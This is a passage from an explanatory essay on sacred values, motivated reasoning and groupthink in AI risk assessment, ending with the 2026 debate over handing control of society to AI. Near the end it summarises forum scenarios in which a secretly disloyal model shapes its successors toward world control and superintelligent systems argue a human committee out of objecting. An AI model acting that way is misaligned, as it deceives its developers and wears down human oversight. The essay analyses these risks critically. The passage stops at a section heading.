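*Moral choice when harming is unavoidable* (Berman and Kupor, 2020) reports six studies, with 2,152 participants, that changed the available options but not the wording. In one study, some participants chose between farmland that would feed 100 families without touching the rainforest and farmland that would feed 500 but require razing an acre of it. Others chose between razing one acre to feed 100 families and razing two to feed 500. Both groups were deciding whether to destroy one more acre to feed 400 more families. In the first group, 46.1% chose to do so, compared with 78.4% in the second.

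The other studies used the same design. The percentages below are the shares of participants who chose more harm in exchange for more benefit.

| Additional harm and benefit | Participants | Harm avoidable | Some harm unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raze an acre of rainforest to feed 400 more families | 380 | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Take a dying child off life support to save money for cancer research | 371 | 28.6% | 69.9% |
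| Give $1 to the opposing party's campaign so that one's own gets $2 more | 331 | 35.1% | 67.5% |
| Make a half-inch hole in the ozone layer to feed 3 million children | 193 | 21.6% | 61.5% |
| Push a person in front of a runaway trolley to save others | 481 | 25.5% | 38.6% or 59.3% |
| Raze an acre of rainforest for four more water-treatment plants (people with a protected value only) | 396 in all | 42.0% | 67.1% |

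The trolley study has two figures because Berman and Kupor varied how many additional lives pushing a second person would save. The lower figure comes from participants for whom the second push saved fewer additional lives than the first. Even they were more willing to push someone than participants who could avoid pushing anyone.

The last study is the most relevant because it measured protected values and gave each participant both kinds of choice. About three-quarters of participants said that no benefit could justify cutting down tropical rainforest. Moments later, 42.0% of this group gave up an acre for the water plants when they could have avoided any felling, and 67.1% gave up an extra acre when they could not. Among the other participants, the figures were 68.4% and 74.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

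Berman and Kupor suggest that a principle such as "destroying the rainforest is wrong" loses its appeal when every option breaks it, and that people then want the violation to at least be worth it. This supports Baron and Spranca's idea of a rule about actions, since a person who cared only about the amount of forest would mind losing the second acre as much as the first. Most of the choices were hypothetical, but the party donations involved real money, paid out through a raffle, and showed the same pattern.

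### Money and apologies in a real conflict

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues objected that the laboratory work relied mainly on North American students and unrealistic stories. They thought this work had led psychologists to conclude too quickly that sacred values are only "pseudosacred". They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

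All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question. Some also said they would reject any trade for peace, no matter how much their people gained, and Ginges and colleagues classed this group as moral absolutists. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers (on giving up land), 54% of the students (on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return) and around 80% of the refugees (on the right of return).

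Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal, assigned at random. In one experiment with settlers, the basic deal required Israel to give up 99% of the West Bank, absorb no refugees and accept a Palestinian state. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. Instead of money, the third added that Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. Because the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel, this concession was almost entirely symbolic.

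Participants who weren't absolutists opposed the deal less when it came with money or another material benefit, as an economist would expect. The same additions made absolutists angrier, more disgusted and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on them. Among absolutist students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half compared with the basic deal. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of strong support for violence fell by three-quarters. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would work, so they probably weren't just judging it a better bargain.

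Politicians on both sides spoke in similar terms. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, said in a 2006 interview, "let Israel apologize for our tragedy in 1948, and then we can talk". Values without centuries of tradition behind them can also produce this reaction. Scientific American describes a study of 75 Iranians who considered a deal to end their country's nuclear programme. Those who held the programme sacred were angrier and less supportive when the deal included $40 billion.

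The surveys were about hypothetical deals, so participants didn't have to turn down real money or live with the war that might follow. People in the middle of a dispute also have reasons to tell a pollster that they wouldn't compromise for money. But participants who read a deal that included money had no more reason to exaggerate their resolve than those who read the basic deal, so a general wish to look tough can't easily explain why they were angrier.

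### Taboo questions feel easy

Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, give reasons to doubt that asking a group to think harder will make it reconsider. They showed 248 people a selection of 22 proposals, such as an insurer charging Black customers more than white ones, and asked why they disapproved. People found it easiest to judge the proposals they liked most and least, and hardest to judge those in the middle. Among the 13 proposals with above-average disapproval, the correlation between disapproval and difficulty was −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

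Lichtenstein and colleagues measured how easy a judgement felt, not how long it took. Their claim that people judge taboo proposals quickly is an inference, based partly on other research in which emotional reactions tend to come faster than reasoned ones. To test whether hard thinking softens disapproval, they made 719 students memorise a seven-digit number or read the proposals with the sentences out of order, and the students disapproved about as much as before. In a third experiment, they told half of 274 participants to think hard and list the relevant considerations. This also made no meaningful difference, and many of the lists consisted of emotional and sometimes vulgar remarks.

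Lichtenstein and colleagues also read Baron and Leshner's results differently, pointing out that although many people gave up a protected value, there was always a group who didn't. In the wheat experiment, the volunteers with the strictest protected values still refused in 61.8% of cases when the benefit was certain and the risk was 1 in 10 million. Their reading is a useful corrective, but this strict group was tiny, and Baron and Leshner's statistical test of it covered only 12 people.

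### Sincere limits or public postures?

Sacred values can be read as sincere constraints, which people would keep to even if it meant real sacrifice, or as postures, which people adopt in public and drop under pressure. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, lean towards the second reading. They argue that deference to sacred values has to decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause.

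Politicians have a motive for posturing. In another of Tetlock's studies, students judged politicians who explained their position on abortion. The more fully a politician acknowledged the trade-off, the less students on the politician's own side trusted them, and students on the other side gave them little credit for it. Only deeply ambivalent students responded well. An AI executive or a minister who has watched this happen to a colleague would have good reason to sound absolute in public, whatever they think in private.

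But most of the people who changed their answers in these experiments were not performing for anyone, and many were filling in a web form alone. Baron and Leshner's explanation seems to fit them better: they sincerely held a rule that they had never tested against difficult cases. The Israeli and Palestinian absolutists had presumably defended their positions many times, which may be one reason they were harder to move. Even they responded to a symbolic concession, so their values weren't mathematically infinite. It seems likely that people hold most sacred values sincerely, that many of these values have exceptions their holders haven't thought about, and that offering money is a poor way to find those exceptions.

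### Putting the question to a group

Suppose a safety team refuses to analyse handover. If the team is taking a position for the sake of an audience, the organiser should collect answers privately and ask about specific cases. If the refusal is a sincere constraint, privacy will help less, and arguing that the analysis could save the company money or win it a contract would be a mistake. The organiser would do better to acknowledge what human control means to the team and present the analysis as a way to protect that control or another value the team shares. An organiser who can't tell whether the refusal is sincere can ask privately and leave out the financial arguments, which should do no harm in either case.

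It may also help to ask people only to estimate how likely something is, which is usually all a risk analyst needs. In nearly all of these experiments, researchers went further and asked people to accept a trade-off.

The same techniques can also manipulate people, because they can work even when the new description is inaccurate. A manager can call a decision about lives a "cost-benefit analysis" so that nobody notices what it trades away. Berman and Kupor's results suggest a subtler method, which is to remove the harmless option. An executive can present a harm as unavoidable by saying that a rival will build a dangerous system anyway. Whether or not this is true, listeners who would otherwise have refused may start to bargain.

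*Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) draws on research on protected values to argue that a taboo against a weapon can stop restraining individuals when it conflicts with another norm they feel bound by. A commander who believes that only a forbidden weapon will save the troops faces a choice between two duties, which is tragic but no longer unthinkable. Before a group accepts that it faces such a choice, it should check whether the harmless option is really gone, preferably with someone who gains nothing from the answer.

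## Do people and groups reason towards the conclusions they want?

People can avoid a conclusion without refusing to discuss it. Through motivated reasoning, a mine owner who dreads a bad survey can read all of it and still sincerely conclude that the seam will last for decades. Motivated reasoning could also distort an assessment of AI risk even where no topic is taboo, but it is hard to prove. Two people who start from different beliefs can disagree about the same evidence without either being biased, so researchers have had to design unusual experiments to isolate the effect of wanting a conclusion to be true. Some of these experiments find an effect, but it is modest and doesn't appear everywhere.

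### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) distinguished between accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it turns out to be, and directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Kunda counted reasoning towards either kind of goal as motivated reasoning, but many later writers use the term only for directional goals such as the mine owner's.

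Accuracy goals usually reduce bias. In studies that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions, and those who expected to be evaluated relied less on ethnic stereotypes when marking essays. Tetlock found that telling people they would have to justify their judgements reduced bias only if they were told before they saw the evidence. If the same is true of risk analysts, a company should tell them about an outside review before they start reading. Accuracy goals can also make judgements worse. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions about a person were swayed more by irrelevant details.

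Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they reach it "only to the extent that reason permits". The bias enters when they search their memories. Students who hope to do well at university recall past successes more readily than failures, and may invent a theory about why people with their personality tend to succeed. They don't notice that a different wish would have brought other memories to mind, so they have what Kunda, borrowing a phrase from other psychologists, called an "illusion of objectivity".

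If Kunda is right, motivated reasoning should be worst where the evidence is thin and open to interpretation. There is far more room for it in estimating the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century than in reading a laboratory result with a clear threshold, because a clever person can make a respectable case for almost any probability of catastrophe.

### Are skilled reasoners more biased?

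If people need a plausible case for the conclusion they want, those who are good at building cases might be the most biased. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this idea in 2013 on 1,111 American adults. They gave each person the results of an invented study and asked what it showed. In one version, the study tested a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
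|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to have done harm, since 75% of those who used it improved (223 out of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't (107 out of 128). Most people see that 223 improved and conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with cities in place of patients and crime in place of rashes. Kahan and colleagues also swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so that the correct answer was sometimes welcome to liberals and sometimes to conservatives.

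Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream version, people who scored well on a test of numeracy (skill and care with numbers) did much better than others, whatever their politics. In the gun-ban version, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's side. Participants were more likely to answer correctly when the data favoured their side, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and by 45 points among people with high numeracy. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate partisans did the arithmetic only when they disliked the obvious reading of the data.

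They also argued that this is rational for the individual. One voter's opinion on gun control has no effect on crime, but an opinion that the voter's peers dislike can lose them friends or business. The argument applies less well to people who assess risks for a living, because their mistakes can do real damage. But an analyst's opinions are also more visible to colleagues than a voter's are.

The finding became famous but has not held up well. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment after publicly committing to a plan of analysis. According to Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, they had about 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap. Yu and Opfer also looked for the effect among 1,000 Americans and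 did not find it when they sorted people by political identity.

Two of the original researchers had defended the result after an earlier attempt to replicate it failed. In *Rumors of the "Non-Replication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are Greatly Exaggerated* (Kahan and Peters, 2017), they reported a successful replication of their own. They argued that the critics' sample was too small to detect the effect, and that a fair test needed participants who represented the American public. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) set out to meet that requirement in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable, and tested for the effect on gun control and four other divisive issues.

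In this study, more numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. Participants were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. So there is decent evidence that politics affects how people read data, but not that numeracy increases this effect. Someone who dismisses AI experts or professional forecasters as merely better at rationalising is relying on the less well-supported part of the original finding.

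Even the basic effect doesn't appear on every political subject. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) tested 1,114 participants with similar problems about lockdowns, masks, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine, and found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans.

### Disagreement without bias

A deeper objection applies to most of this research. Suppose that two forecasters consider whether a certain kind of AI system is dangerous. One starts at 20% and the other at 1%. A new test then produces a result that is three times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update:

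odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4, and tripling those odds gives 3 to 4, or about 43%. A probability of 1% equals odds of 1 to 99, and tripling those gives 3 to 99, or about 3%. Both forecasters have treated the evidence the same way, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 19 percentage points to 40. An observer might well accuse the second forecaster of ignoring the test.

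Prior beliefs also affect how much people should trust a source. Suppose the forecasters read a study by a team they know nothing about. They think it equally likely that the team is excellent and always right, or hopeless and no better than a coin toss. The study reports that the danger is real. If p is a forecaster's prior probability that the danger is real, the chance that the team is excellent is now

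p / (p + ½)

This comes to 29% for the first forecaster and 2% for the second. If the study had reported that the system was safe, they would have put the chance at 62% and 66%. The second forecaster dismisses the team when it brings bad news and mostly trusts it when it brings good news. This double standard follows from Bayes' rule and an honest prior. A double standard is therefore weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, unless the critic can show that the assessor's prior beliefs don't justify it.

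Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make this kind of objection to the two most common experimental designs. In one, which Kahan and colleagues used, researchers describe the same study as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to either the participant's own party or the opposing one. Both designs are meant to change only what people want to believe. But an unwelcome conclusion is usually also surprising, and people may reasonably trust their own party more, so the experiments change several things at once.

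Researchers can try to address this by asking people beforehand what they believe. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for prior beliefs, the effect of politics fell only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.1 percentage points. But in an unplanned analysis, Yu and Opfer found that numeracy did widen the gap between people whose prior beliefs matched the data and people whose beliefs didn't. The pattern appeared for the skin cream as well as the gun ban, and hardly anyone's identity depends on a skin cream. This suggests that some of what looks like political loyalty may be ordinary attachment to an existing opinion.

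The second forecaster may still be biased, because a wish could have shaped the 1% estimate years earlier even if every update since has been sound. The objection shows only that nobody can detect that wish from how the forecaster responds to the latest evidence.

### News that should change nobody's mind

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided the problem by giving people a message from which a perfect reasoner would learn nothing. About 1,000 Americans were first asked a factual question on a subject such as crime under President Obama or racial discrimination in hiring. Each answered with a figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low.

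Each participant then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than that figure. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which, and had to estimate the chance that the message came from True News.

Take a participant who has put the crime figure at a level that is equally likely to be too high or too low. A message that it is too low has a 50% chance of coming from True News and the same chance of coming from Fake News, so it provides no clue about its source. This holds whatever the participant believed to begin with, because Thaler built each message around that person's own estimate. In Thaler's model,

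logit P(true | message) = logit p + log [P(message | true) / P(message | fake)] + φm

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and p is the chance of True News before the message arrives. The middle term is the ordinary effect of evidence. Both of its probabilities are one half here, so it equals the logarithm of 1, which is zero. In the last term, m is how much more the participant would like the message to be true than false, and φ is how much this preference affects their reasoning. If a participant's estimate moves, either the last term isn't zero or the participant has made a mistake.

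Participants rated a message 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it suited their party than if it didn't. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine political questions and larger among strong partisans. On three neutral questions, trust was between the two levels, which suggests that people trusted welcome news too much and unwelcome news too little. A second experiment a year later produced the same findings.

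The messages contained no information, but they also changed what people believed about the facts. Participants were more likely to revise their answers away from the average than towards it. They also trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true ones that would have corrected them. In this setting, people's beliefs moved further apart even without different sources of information.

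The design also has weaknesses. It works only if people report the midpoint of their beliefs accurately, because a participant who privately thinks the answer is probably higher will reasonably trust a message that agrees. Thaler checked for this and found it unlikely to explain the results. Thaler also assumed that Democrats and Republicans would want particular answers, which is a fair guess for a group but may be wrong for an individual. Finally, real evidence rarely arrives as a message that is either always right or always wrong.

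### Arguing for a side

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that used realistic information. They relied on a different property of Bayes' rule, which is that the order of the evidence shouldn't affect the final belief. If people read arguments about a policy and also learn that their party supports it, they should reach the same belief whichever comes first. But if party loyalty distorts how they read the arguments, the party's position should affect their belief more when they learn it before reading.

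The first test used real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Endorsements had a strong effect, more than twice that of a favourable argument, but the order made no difference. People apparently followed their party because they took its support as a sign that the policy was good.

In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those assigned to argue against. When people knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Because the sides were assigned at random, prior beliefs can't explain these differences.

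The first experiment used quite different questions from Thaler's, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Thaler asked about guns, climate and immigration, where most partisans already know which answer they are supposed to like. A ballot proposition with support in both parties may not stir much party loyalty. Little and Nunnari suggest that their results matter most for politicians and activists, who spend their time arguing. The same could be true of people on either side of the public argument about AI, and perhaps of an analyst whose manager asks for "the case that this model is safe" before the analyst has seen the test results.

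### How denial spreads through a group

These experiments tested people one at a time, but risk assessors work in organisations, where each person's fate depends partly on what others do. Roland Bénabou showed in *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets* (2013) how this dependence can cause denial to spread, even without pressure to conform.

In Bénabou's model, members of a group work on a joint project and receive a public signal about whether it will succeed. They care about the outcome, but they also live with hope or dread until it arrives, and this gives them a reason to ignore or forget bad news. Four quantities matter most:

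- θ is the value of the project, which is positive if the news is good and negative if it is bad.
- α is the share of a member's outcome that depends on that member's own effort, so 1 − α is the share that depends on everyone else.
- s is the weight that members put on their feelings about the future.
- c is the cost of working on the project.

A simplified version shows how the model works. Suppose the news is bad. A realist accepts it and stops work, whereas a member in denial becomes convinced that the project is fine and carries on. Let d be the share of the other members who are in denial, and write θ_H for the project's value if the news is good and θ_L for its value if the news is bad. The advantage of denial over realism is then

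sθ_H − c − α|θ_L| + s(1 − α)|θ_L|d

The first term is the pleasure of false hope. The next two are the downsides of denial, which are wasted effort and the damage done by one's own share of the work. The last term produces the contagion. When colleagues press on with a harmful project, a realist dreads what they are about to cause. Denial removes this dread, which gets worse as more colleagues press on.

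In an invented example, the project is worth 10 if the news is good and −10 if it is bad, with c = 2, α = 0.2 and s = 0.3.

| Share of colleagues in denial | Total payoff for a realist | Total payoff for a member in denial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 |
| Half | −5.2 | −5 |
| All | −10.4 | −9 |

Realism is the better choice if everyone else is realistic, but denial becomes more comfortable once more than about 42% of the others are in denial. The same people with the same evidence can therefore settle into realism or denial, and they end up far worse off in denial.

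Denial is contagious only when other people's errors are harmful. If a colleague's overconfidence helps everyone, for example by keeping a worthwhile project alive through a bad year, the truth becomes easier to face, so denial tends to limit itself. Bénabou also found that both realism and denial spread from leaders to subordinates, because subordinates depend more on a leader's decisions than the leader depends on any one of theirs.

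The model shows that this could happen, not that it does in any particular organisation. In the model, denial is most tempting when people feel a great deal of dread and have little control. People are in that position if they hold the common view that advanced AI is dangerous, that rivals will build it anyway and that resigning wouldn't change much. The model explains only false comfort, so if a group is too gloomy about AI, the explanation has to be something else, such as loyalty to a community in which alarm is the accepted opinion.

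### When everyone privately disagrees

A group can also stay silent about a danger that most of its members believe in. This happens under pluralistic ignorance, when many members privately hold a view but each thinks that few others do. Each member takes the others' silence to mean that they see no danger, although the others are silent for the same reason.

In a 1987 study, Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland gave groups of students an article that was almost impossible to understand. The students could ask the experimenter for help, but none did. Each attributed their own silence to embarrassment but assumed the others were silent because they had understood the article.

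*Misperceived Social Norms* (Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a field experiment on how learning their peers' true views affected men in Saudi Arabia. The researchers surveyed about 500 young married men in Riyadh, and 87% said anonymously that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure, then offered all of them a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who did not. A few months later, the wives of the informed men were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

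The researchers corrected only the men's beliefs about each other and gave no new arguments about whether women should work, so the men's own opinions can't have been the main thing holding them back. The result may not carry over to a team of AI researchers, who talk to each other more than strangers in a survey session do. But it suggests a way to distinguish pluralistic ignorance from the denial in Bénabou's model. In an anonymous poll, people in denial would still give reassuring answers, while people who were only keeping quiet would reveal their concern.

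### Who is biased about AI risk?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, is a good test case for accusations of motive. It brought together 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, did little to close the gap. The institute later organised structured debates between concerned and sceptical forecasters to find out why.

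A sceptic might say that AI experts have a motive to see danger. Many chose the field because they were worried, and their grants, friendships and sense of purpose may depend on the worry being justified. A critic of the superforecasters could say that they have a motive to give low estimates. They made their reputations by trusting historical rates over dramatic predictions, so a high estimate would be unpleasant to believe and would also make them look gullible to the people whose respect they value most.

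Both stories are plausible, so we can't tell from the motives which group is wrong. The truth could lie between the two estimates, above both or below both. Each group would also have its motive even if it were right. If AI were very dangerous, worried people would still go into AI safety and come to depend on it for a living, and if it weren't, good forecasters would still be proud of keeping calm. The motives are about equally likely to exist either way, so by Bayes' rule they should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

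The stories also explain very little, because critics can adapt them to any answer. Some AI experts work for companies that would profit if people thought AI was safe, and a superforecaster could win a lot of attention by predicting disaster. If the experts had given the lower number, critics could have blamed their industry ties.

A small motivated bias could in principle account for the whole gap between the two medians, which differ by a factor of about eight in odds. If trust in Thaler's experiment was centred on 50%, each message moved the odds of two opposing partisans apart by a factor of about 1.4. About six such messages would separate them by a factor of eight if the effects built up, which Thaler didn't test, and a forecaster reads far more than six articles about AI. Different priors could also account for the gap without any bias, as they did for the two forecasters at 20% and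 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's short-term predictions with events up to 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This counts against the accusation that the experts exaggerated what AI could do. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on how dangerous capable systems are and how well people control them.

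In 2025 the institute also began a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, of more than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, and a group of superforecasters. In the first results, the two groups mostly agreed about AI's near future, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. The early questions were mainly about what AI will be able to do and how it will affect society, so the results don't show whether the two groups still disagree about the risk of extinction.

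A fair accusation of motive would need evidence that fits one side better than the other. Little and Nunnari's experiment compared people who knew their side before reading the evidence with people who learned it afterwards. Researchers could do something similar by recording people's estimates of AI risk before they join an AI company or a safety group and asking again a year later. They would also need to follow applicants who were rejected, since public news might change everyone's estimates. If the people hired moved towards their new colleagues' views and the rejected applicants did not, motivated reasoning would be a plausible explanation. Confidential information that new employees see could also explain the difference, so researchers would have to rule that out first.

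## How was the idea of handing control to AI debated in 2026?

In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued publicly about handover, the deliberate transfer of authority over society to AI. The dispute showed signs of a taboo, as many participants spoke of human control in absolute terms and some harshly criticized anyone who seemed willing to trade it away. But other writers defended handover openly, and the companies involved had money at stake, so the episode is a good test of how much the psychology of taboo can explain.

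### The "silent consensus"

On October 22, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI policy, gave a lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which AI surpasses human intelligence and gradually takes control of companies and governing bodies. Ball called this the "silent consensus" and said people shared it because they had "the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it was good.

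Ball said he despised the idea, and he gave a factual reason to doubt it. If someone who believed in the silent consensus five or ten years ago had heard a description of today's AI, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about the speed of displacement, but it is weaker evidence about how far displacement will eventually go, since a slow displacement could end in the same place as a fast one. Ball also admitted that he could be wrong, and said that if AI-run companies began to beat human competitors, many basic tenets of liberalism might have to go.

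In November, Ball (2026) turned the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, on OpenAI's website, with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily the company's.

Ball was describing a prediction, and a person can expect a handover of control to AI while dreading it. As the argument spread, people often treated the prediction as a recommendation.

### Alexander and Teslo

Also in October, Scott Alexander, of the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, published an essay titled "Against Against Handover". The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander separated two ideas that critics tend to lump together. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humanity's expense, and Alexander wrote that almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Handoverism still puts human interests first but holds that AI systems in control would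 serve them best. Alexander found handoverism plausible if the systems were aligned, meaning that they pursued the aims people intended. The essay describes five versions, including "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman".

The fifth version is called "God". In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo quotes Alexander's suggestion that people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned could simply tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thought Alexander favoured this version, but she was not certain.

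Teslo published the essay on November 11, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. It opens with a remark by someone who builds AI at one of the large companies. This person said that rule by an AI was "not my preferred outcome" but would be better than everyone dying. They said nobody could now stop superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), and that AI rule seemed to be the only option once it arrived. This closely matches Ball's description of people who expect handover without wanting it. Teslo had also met people who welcomed the idea, and believed that both groups were sincere and not engaged in "marketing hype".

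Teslo's own objection was about democracy. Even if handing control to AI went well, people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided, and Teslo could not see when most of humanity would have agreed to that.

Teslo also estimated how common the view was. By Parekh's account, the figure was 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the large AI companies, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. This was an impression from conversations, not a survey, and it covered everyone from enthusiasts to people who were merely resigned to handover. In December, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) repeated the figure as the share who *support* handover. Nobody knows the true proportion, and a poll's result would depend heavily on whether it counted only supporters or also people who were resigned.

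The word soon reached a larger audience when the venture capitalist Bill Gurley wrote on X on November 16 that everyone thinking about AI should become familiar with "handoverism". He defined it as the belief that humanity either should or inevitably will give AI control of the world, which combined a recommendation with a prediction.

### The Axios report

On November 25, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) brought Anthropic into the dispute. Unnamed sources told Madison Mills, a reporter at Axios, that many people inside the company thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Readers had no way to check whether "some employees"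 meant a dozen people or half the company.

Mills also collected public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". The same month, he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024, he predicted that AI systems could lead research teams and give orders to humans, and he described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought people should be rewarded for. But he also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. Most of these remarks concern particular jobs. The one about the economy comes closest to government, and Amodei presented it only as a possibility.

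An old Anthropic slide that became public during a lawsuit described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Executives at rival companies had already spoken up for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, cited Genesis and said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents."

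Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, saying that people should not give up governing themselves even if a ruler could decide more efficiently than a democracy. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeated slogans about human agency without doing anything different in their products.

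Axios stood by its report. The report and Amodei's reply conflict less than their tone suggests, because the unnamed sources described some employees' beliefs and Amodei described his own. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. This doesn't rule out the beliefs attributed to employees, since a person could train an obedient model today and still expect to hand over authority to a later one.

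### Tasks, research and government

Amodei complained that the report had not clearly distinguished an AI that completes a task from an AI that governs. He also treated AI that builds new AI as a separate problem. Participants in the debate often conflated the three, though they raise quite different questions.

| What people hand over | Example | Amodei's stated view | How people could take it back |
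|---|---|---|---|
| A task | An AI drives a car or designs a cancer drug from start to finish. | Desirable in many cases, though society may need to slow it down to protect jobs | Recall the software and put people back in charge of the task. |
| AI research | Models design and train their own successors. | Needs meaningful human supervision, and perhaps limits | Halt training and return to an earlier model, if anyone notices the problem in time. |
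| Government | An AI decides on laws, budgets and the use of force. | Opposed | The AI would have to give up power, or people would have to defeat it. |

Given these distinctions, someone can ride in a driverless taxi every day and oppose government by AI without contradiction. Amodei's remark about life-critical cases seems to be about tasks, and his prediction is about research teams. Neither is evidence that he wants an AI to govern.

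In practice, one kind of handover can turn into another. *Types of handoff to AIs*, a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. People hand over decisions when an AI makes them, or when a human formally approves whatever the AI recommends. They hand over trust when the AI could seriously harm them if it chose to, no matter who makes the decisions. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a program has handed over a little trust, because the AI could have hidden a security flaw in the code.

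The draft's larger examples come from a fictional scenario called AI 2027. In one, an AI company asks its best model to design a more powerful successor. The company's leaders still give the orders, but if the model is secretly disloyal, it and its successors could end up controlling the world. In another, a committee of humans has the final say over a group of superintelligent systems. Whenever the committee objects, the systems explain why it is wrong, and eventually it stops objecting. The systems then make the most important decisions, even though no law has changed.

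AI research is therefore where a series of sensible delegations could most easily become a larger handover of control. Amodei similarly argued for keeping humans involved because AI systems that build their successors with too much autonomy could improve too fast for people to control them or adapt.

The draft also defines its terms too broadly. One commenter objected that in some sense shareholders already "hand off trust" to their employees, who could wreck the company if they all decided to. Such a broad definition lets a writer show that handover is inevitable and then conclude, without further argument, that a dangerous version is inevitable too.

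### The responses in December

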